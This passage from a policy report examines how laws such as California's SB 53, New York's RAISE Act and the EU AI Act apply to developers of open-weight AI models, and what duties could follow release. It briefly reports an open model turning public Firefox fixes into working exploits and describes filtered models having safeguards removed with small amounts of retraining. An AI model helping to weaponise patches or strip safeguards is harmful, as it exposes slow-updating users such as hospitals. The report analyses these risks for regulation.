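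Attackers can also use each fix to find the flaw it repaired. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. But the repaired code is public before the update reaches users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but hospitals and small companies that update once a quarter would remain exposed, and criminals often target them.

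The time to prepare may also shrink. If open models had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview in April, Mozilla would have had no head start.

### Which laws bind developers of open models

Four laws regulate the developers of the most capable models directly:

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and notice of critical incidents within 15 days |
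| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 calculations | Documentation and, for the stricter group, testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and security |

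None of these laws exempts the most capable open models. California counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as opening a paid service. The EU excuses open-source developers from some of the paperwork, but not if their model is in the stricter group. The European Commission doesn't consider a model open source if its licence restricts how people may use it, so Moonshot might not get the exemption for Kimi K3, which it released under its own licence. GLM-5.3 Flash, which has the permissive MIT licence, would have a better claim.

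The American thresholds leave out some important developers. Amazon and Alibaba easily exceed the revenue threshold, but a start-up that publishes an equally capable model may not. In California, that start-up would have to report on its models and on incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance but a poor measure of danger once the weights are open, because a small company's model can spread as widely as a large one's. Training computation is a better measure, but a regulator would have to get the figure from a company in Beijing that has no obligation to publish it at home.

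The laws formally apply to Chinese developers that pass the thresholds. The EU requires a foreign company with a model in the stricter group to appoint a representative in Europe, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission some power over Alibaba and much less over a laboratory that only uploads a file to Hugging Face. An American state would have the same trouble establishing jurisdiction and collecting money as a victim suing Alibaba. Its attorney general has more resources than a victim, but New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which a large company could easily pay.

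People who alter a released model mostly escape all four laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered protein models with at most 1.3 billion tokens (the small units in which a model reads its data), or about 0.4% of the 315 billion used in the original training. Protein models are not general-purpose, but the proportion suggests that a person could remove a safeguard from a large language model without coming near the threshold.

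### What a law could ask for after release

The duties that work best for open models end at release. Until then, a developer can test the model, publish a framework and have an auditor check its compliance. After that, California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to report incidents. Developers of closed models can find incidents in their own records, but developers of open models learn about most of them from the news, if at all. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because it also sells access to its models and could have examined the Zhuhai hacker's account.

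The EU goes furthest, since the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could remove listings but not the copies that UNC6508 or others had already installed.

Some duties would still make sense. A law could require developers to keep testing their old models, because any new technique for misusing the published model also works on the developer's identical copy. Developers who found a new danger would have to warn hosts, software makers and governments so that those groups could defend themselves. The law could also require developers to publish a safer version and stop promoting the old one, though only careful users would switch.

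A law could also set the length of the waiting period before release. Z.AI gave security firms two weeks with GLM-5.3, while Mozilla needed a month with a stronger model to fix 14 months' worth of bugs. A longer period would help only if software makers used it, and a competitor abroad could publish a similar model before a company that obeyed the rule. Regulators could apply the waiting period to hosts, as California will do with labels from January 2027, so that no large American site listed a model until its developer had met the conditions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such rule for hosts.
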